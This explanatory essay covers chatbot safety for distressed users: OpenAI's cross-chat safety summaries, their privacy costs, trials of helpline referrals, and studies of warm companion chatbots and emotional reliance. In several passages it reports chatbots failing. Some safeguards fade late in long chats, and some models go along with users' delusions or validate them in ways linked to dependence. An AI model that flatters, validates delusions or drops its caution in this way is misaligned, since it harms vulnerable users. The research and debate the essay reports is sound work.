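Even a model whose safeguards last through a long conversation can miss a warning sign from an earlier one. In Common Sense Media's tests, Claude's caution largely disappeared when a tester opened a new chat.

In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short-lived notes meant to deal with this problem. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them as brief factual statements, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious concern about suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to write a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long it should stay in use. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to give more weight to earlier context, whether from the notes or from the same chat.

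| Type of risk | Rise in safe responses across several chats | Rise in safe responses within one long chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 50% |
| Harm to others | 52% | 16% |

The figures for several chats come from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is hard to tell how good the results are. If 39% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 50% to about 70%, or from 20% to 28%. OpenAI wrote the test conversations and made them difficult, so the results show that the notes can help, but not how often they help in ordinary use.

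In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters more for a note than for an ordinary reply, because a mistaken note can influence every sensitive conversation until it expires. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes.

Keeping the notes short and factual is probably wise. In Aquilina and colleagues' experiment, models that summarised the whole conversation before replying became less likely to recommend help, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. A note such as "The user said on Monday that they wanted to die" is useful in the next chat, but a recap of the user's belief that they have a divine mission could restart the delusion.

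### The privacy cost of remembering distress

A safety summary is a software-generated record that a particular person may be suicidal or dangerous. Most of these records could be wrong. The classifier in the earlier example caught 95% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. If it triggered these records, nearly nine in ten would be about people in no danger.

A mistaken note does limited harm if only ChatGPT uses it. A mistaken note about a crime novelist, for example, leads to some overcautious answers for a while, but nobody visits or calls. The note also adds little to what OpenAI already holds if the user has kept the original chats. But a one-line note about someone's mental state is much easier to search for, leak or demand in a lawsuit than the same information spread over hundreds of pages.

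The benefit seems to outweigh that drawback for suicide and violence, where missing a sign can be fatal, provided that the notes actually expire. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many days the notes last or mention any way for users to read or correct them. Users should be able to do both, and deleting a chat should delete any note based on it. Otherwise, people who delete a painful conversation will believe it is gone when the most sensitive part remains.

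Extending the notes to cover delusions would be harder to justify. The extension would have helped someone like Allan Brooks, whom the current notes don't cover because he threatened neither himself nor anyone else. But delusions can last for months, so the notes would have to be kept much longer, and they would record people's beliefs as well as their statements about danger. The software can't reliably tell a delusion from an unusual religious conviction, so it shouldn't store notes on either.

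### Separating length from content

An experiment could show why safeguards fail late in a conversation. A developer would collect several hundred difficult messages, such as a statement of suicidal intent or a request to confirm a delusion, and put each one after different histories:

- no earlier messages
- 400 messages about ordinary tasks
- 400 messages from a distressed user whom the chatbot had answered well
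- 400 messages in which the chatbot had gone along with a delusion.

If 400 messages about spreadsheets made the final reply worse, the problem would be length, and the developer could shorten what the model sees or repeat its instructions. If only the last history made it worse, the model would be copying its own earlier mistakes, and the best remedy would be to prevent the first few. If distress made the reply worse even after good replies, capping would be the most promising method to test next. The developer could then rerun the failed conversations with capping, with repeated instructions, and with a short safety note in place of the old messages.

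The experiment would have to use current models with their real system prompts and memory, and developers would still need to check its results against real use. With users' consent, a developer could take conversations that had passed 500 messages and send the latest message to the same model in a new chat, along with a safety note. Clinicians would then compare the replies from the two chats without knowing which was which. If they regularly preferred the reply from the new chat, the developer would have good reason to move long conversations with distressed users to a new chat automatically, and to tell users when it did.

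## Do referrals and usage limits help people?

Clinicians can judge which of two replies is better, but not whether the person who received it called anyone, slept, or felt better a week later. Most tests of chatbots assess only the replies. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), for example, found that general-purpose chatbots gave a crisis referral in 82.9% of test conversations about suicidal thoughts and companion apps in only 5.4%, but this difference matters only if referrals lead people to get help.

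No known trial measures whether a chatbot's referrals reduce self-harm. The closest evidence is about whether people who see a helpline's details contact it, and the trials on that question tested online services other than chatbots.

### What 53 people did after a crisis conversation

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep.

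Many took some other useful step. A fifth sought professional care after the conversation, 18% talked to someone they knew, and 22% used a coping exercise the chatbot suggested. Some would probably have done so anyway, but the study has no comparison group to show how many.

The reasons people gave for choosing a chatbot help explain why they didn't call a helpline. A third feared that other people would judge them, and a quarter didn't want to burden anyone. Calling a helpline would mean talking to a stranger, which is what they were trying to avoid. Ajmani and colleagues therefore recommend "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot might ask who could support the user tomorrow and help them practise what to say.

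The finding that none of the 53 people described calling a helpline is only limited evidence against referrals. Only four of them described turning to the chatbot while actively suicidal. The researchers also asked for people's most memorable experience of using AI in a crisis, and someone who went on to call a helpline might remember that night for the call rather than the chatbot. Even with no callers in the sample, the true rate could be around one in 20. If one in 20 of the 1.5 million people per billion who show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week called a helpline, that would be 75,000 people. A referral that nearly everyone ignores could still be worth giving, as long as some callers benefit and would not have called without it.

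Even among people who seek help in a mental health crisis, only a minority contact a helpline. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults* reports a survey in which 17.5% of those who sought help contacted the 988 helpline and more than half went to a health care provider.

### Three trials of helpline referrals

Psychologists were testing ways to get people to use crisis services before ChatGPT existed. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, by Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, describes a 2017 experiment on Koko, an app where people post about their troubles and other users reply. Software and human moderators identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis, and Koko showed all of them a list of crisis services.

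Koko also asked about half of them how likely they were to use the list. Only 22% answered "very likely". The others could pick a reason for holding back and read a short response to it. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53%) and that they didn't want anyone to call the police (43%). Koko told those who picked the second reason that fewer than 1% of calls lead to an emergency visit.

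Among people who answered a follow-up question several hours later, 48.9% of those who got the extra messages reported using a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the others. But 59% of participants never answered. If none of them used a service, the rates were 20.5% and 16.1%, so Koko would have to send the extra messages to about 23 people for one more to use a service.

The answers may also be unreliable. Among people who had told Koko that they weren't in crisis, 41% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some had denied a real crisis, but others may have reported using a service when they had only opened a link.

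*Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect among people whom social media platforms had sent to Koko. Some received the 988 number and others a one-minute exercise designed to increase hope and help-seeking. Hopelessness fell more in the exercise group over the next ten minutes, and these users were twice as likely to report using the resources they had received. Those resources could include something much easier than phoning a stranger, so the doubling may not mean twice as many calls. A co-founder of Koko was an author of both studies.

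A Dutch trial measured what people did instead of asking them. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited visitors to the national helpline's website who had severe suicidal thoughts but little inclination to contact it. Half received general advice, and the other half received a message that addressed their own reason for not calling, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. Everyone could then click "exit" or "helpline".

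| Trial | What the researchers tested | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | Responses to users' reasons for not calling | Reported using a crisis service | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Cohen and colleagues | A one-minute exercise instead of the usual 988 message | Reported using the resources received | 78.0% | 38.6% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | A message about the user's own reason for not calling | Clicked the link to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |

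The tailored message did not significantly affect clicks, although people who read it said they were slightly more likely to contact the helpline later. Nobody could check whether they did, because the helpline is anonymous. This should lower confidence in the two Koko results, which rely entirely on what people reported.

Normally, fewer than 10% of people with severe suicidal thoughts go from the Dutch website's self-test to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, about a third of each group clicked the link, even though the researchers had excluded the people most willing to call. Volunteers for a study may be unusually cooperative, but the plain choice between two buttons may also have increased clicks more than any wording did. A developer could easily offer a similar choice by ending a crisis reply with a button that opens a chat with a counsellor.

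### Do the helplines themselves save lives?

A referral can prevent self-harm only if the service it leads to helps the person. In one study, 44% of callers whom the American crisis line referred to mental health care used that care, according to *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts*.

The evidence on whether hotlines reduce suicide deaths is mixed. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* compares US states before and after the 988 hotline launched in July 2022. States that had previously left more calls unanswered improved their service the most, but they had no detectable fall in suicide deaths relative to other states. A study described in Scientific American found fewer suicides among young adults after the launch than earlier trends predicted. Comparing states is a better way to rule out the effects of other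 national changes in the same years, but it could miss a modest benefit because suicide is rare and most people in distress never call.

### Trials of warmer and colder chatbots

Researchers have run better experiments on emotional reliance, because they can ethically assign healthy adults to use a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 adults to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. The voices at first seemed to leave people less lonely and dependent than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot for longer ended the trial lonelier and more dependent, though participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more.

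That trial had no group without a chatbot, but Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included one in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 adults to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more, but this measure counted good and bad effects alike. A sample of this size could also miss a small average harm, or a serious one that affected only a few people.

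The most informative trial varied the chatbot's behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered the open model Llama 3.1 70B to produce five versions. The warmest expressed emotions, claimed lived experiences and signalled that it cared about the user, while the coldest was formal and avoided any relationship. The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

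| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Wanting to consult the AI or act on its advice | 2.7 points higher |
| Helpfulness | No significant difference |
| Emotional health and social health | No significant difference |

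Over time, people also found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, which cut the warm versions' lead from 11 points to 4. A developer that tested two versions for a day would therefore overestimate how much people value the warmer one. Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and by the researchers' measure the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level of warmth.

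This is good evidence that human-like behaviour causes attachment, and that reducing this behaviour makes models only a little less helpful. It supports OpenAI's rules against models telling teenagers that they have feelings. The warm versions also made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious, which is worrying because that belief was the most common theme in the delusions Morrin and colleagues analysed.

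But the trial did not show that attachment made anyone's life worse. Discussing personal matters for a month left people with very slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics (0.06 of a standard deviation). A comparison with people who had used the AI only once suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the personal ones had no effect, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to that comparison group.

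Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they consider a sign of dependency. That rate isn't alarming in itself, because about a quarter of people would show the pattern by chance if the two trends were random and unrelated. The comparison between versions is more meaningful. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one more for every 11.

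These findings all come from short daily sessions with ordinary adults whom the researchers monitored for safety. Someone who spends five hours a night with a companion chatbot might respond very differently.

### When does reliance become a problem?

A developer that wants to reduce reliance has to decide which users rely on AI too much. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in November, distinguishes between reliance, overreliance and relational harm. Reliance is any use of an AI for emotional support, and may be harmless. It becomes overreliance when it is compulsive, crowds out other sources of support or weakens the person's own judgment. Relational harm is the damage that may follow, such as isolation or a deteriorating friendship.

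Nguyen and colleagues applied the classification to 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding role-play. At least one behaviour associated with overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 10.5% showed visible harm. A developer that intervened at the first such behaviour would interrupt about six conversations for every one with visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to repeated and combined behaviours instead. This is technically plausible, since freely available models detected 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. However, some harm never appears in a transcript, and people may be less willing to donate their worst conversations.

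Users' own sense of dependence may not match researchers' measures. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who felt dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. A trial that used only those questionnaires could miss people who feel dependent.

The survey also asked how features of a chatbot's design influenced people's use. Only validation of users' thoughts and feelings clearly separated dependent users from the rest, with median ratings of 4 and 3 out of 5 respectively. The researchers ignored smaller differences, so other features may matter too. The result fits the argument for reducing sycophancy, but it can't show that validation causes dependence, because people who already depend on a chatbot may seek or notice validation more.

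### A chatbot that challenges beliefs

If validation keeps some people stuck, a chatbot that questions their beliefs might help them more. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* with 254 adults who had been through a breakup. About half had one conversation, typically 20 minutes long, with a chatbot called overit. The rest only filled in surveys.

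Overit asks what happened, identifies a painful belief such as "I'll never find love again", and examines the evidence for and against it. It then helps the user consider other explanations and describe what has changed. The researchers worried that a model asked to be both supportive and challenging would mostly be supportive, so they used one request to the model to write each reply and another to check whether the conversation had identified and challenged a belief. Developers could use a similar check to keep a general chatbot from drifting into agreement.

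Distress scores started at about 35 in both groups. After seven days, they had fallen by 9.2 points in the chatbot group and 3.7 in the group without a chatbot. In the main analysis, which also used data from people who dropped out, the difference was 5.4 points. After about a month, the difference had shrunk to 2.9 points, mostly because the people without a chatbot had kept improving.

A warm chatbot can therefore dispute what people believe about themselves and still leave them feeling better. But the comparison group talked to nobody, so sympathetic listening might have worked just as well. About a third of participants dropped out before the seven-day survey. A belief like "I'll never find love again" is also much easier to question than a belief that the police are sending messages through number plates.

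### Frictions and reminders

Frictions are small obstacles that slow people down. Experiments on social media have found that some, such as timed lockouts and reminders of the user's goals, can reduce mindless scrolling, though they also annoy people. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six frictions inside a chatbot in August. One required a prompt of at least 20 words, another hid each answer again after 15 seconds, and a third made the chatbot reply only with questions.

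The 24 participants used the chatbots for short writing tasks. All six frictions made the tasks longer and harder, but also made people feel that the writing was more their own. Effects on memory were less consistent. Friction worked best when people put the extra effort into the task, and worst when they put it into dealing with the interface. This suggests that a chatbot could ask a lonely user what they would say to a friend before offering its own draft. The study doesn't show that friction reduces emotional reliance, which it wasn't designed to test.

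Frictions need to switch off in a crisis, just as break reminders do. Someone who has just managed to type "I can't do this" should not have to write 20 words before getting an answer.

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human often tells them something they already know. Some of the people who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues had chosen a chatbot because it couldn't judge them or feel burdened, so telling them that it is a machine would only confirm their reason for using it. A reminder might do more for someone who is starting to believe that the chatbot is conscious, but one line of text may not outweigh hours of conversation that suggest otherwise. Changing what the model claims about itself seems more promising, since Kirk and colleagues showed that such behaviour affects people's beliefs.

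Developers can easily test break reminders by showing them to a random half of a group of consenting adults for two months, then comparing how long each half used the app, how they slept and how much time they spent with others.

### Changing or withdrawing a companion

Limits can also hurt people who have become attached. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described it as the loss of a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. The anger over GPT-4o and the teenagers' reactions to Character.AI's ban are similar. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) includes a Reddit post in which a user described long emotional dependence and then distress after a platform changed. These accounts show that such distress occurs, but not how common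 it is.

The British trial gives some idea of how quickly attachment can form. Sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, as participants faced losing daily access. When the trial ended, they could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Making a companion abruptly cold before removing it might therefore add to users' distress, although nobody in the trial experienced such a switch.

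Preventing users from becoming attached to a companion is safer than taking the companion away later. If a developer needs to withdraw one, doing so gradually and with notice, as Character.AI did, is a sensible precaution, though the approach is untested as a treatment.

### A trial with outcomes that matter

To find out whether referrals reduce self-harm, a large developer could work with independent researchers and a crisis service. It would ask adult users in advance whether they would join a study if they later showed signs of suicidal thoughts. If a user who had agreed then showed such signs, software would assign them randomly to one of two responses. The first would be the developer's usual supportive reply with a helpline number. The second would also ask what might stop the person from contacting the helpline, respond to that obstacle, and offer a button that opens a chat with a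 counsellor.

The researchers would record whether each person reached the service, then follow everyone for six months through surveys and, with permission, hospital records. The main outcome would be hospital treatment for self-harm. If 5% of the first group needed it and the second response cut this to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is less than 1% of the people who would show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a single week among a billion users. Deaths would be much harder to study, because detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.16% would take about 176,000 people in each group.

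A second trial could test usage limits with heavy users of companion chatbots who want to cut down. Researchers would assign participants to the ordinary product, a daily limit they set themselves, or a version that gradually becomes less human-like. For six months, the researchers would measure sleep, loneliness and time spent with other people. They would also ask whether participants use other chatbots, because a limit achieves little if people move to another app.

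The main ethical obstacle is that researchers can't withhold help from suicidal people to see what happens. Everyone in the referral trial would have to receive a helpline number, so the trial could compare one referral with another but couldn't test whether referring people is better than saying nothing. The researchers would also have to step in if they learned someone was in immediate danger, which would probably shrink the difference between the groups.

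Consent is difficult too. Koko assigned people at random when they signed up, under general terms that allowed research, and Jaroszewski and colleagues ask how much an app should tell users about such experiments. A person in crisis is in no state to read a consent form. Asking beforehand solves this, but it leaves out people who never expect to need help, such as Allan Brooks, and those who don't want anyone to know they need it. Following people through hospital records also means they give up their anonymity, which would put off users who fear a visit from the police. The crisis service could reduce this problem by recording a random study code instead of a name.

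Smaller trials suggest these obstacles are manageable even with young people. In *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*, Allan, Khazem and colleagues assigned 51 teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three single-session interventions, one of which was a chat-based crisis plan. A trial hundreds of times larger would need an outside safety board that could stop it as soon as one group was clearly doing worse. Developers already change their crisis replies for millions of people at once, usually without a comparison group. If they introduced the next change to a random half of consenting users first, a mistake would affect fewer people and be much easier to notice.
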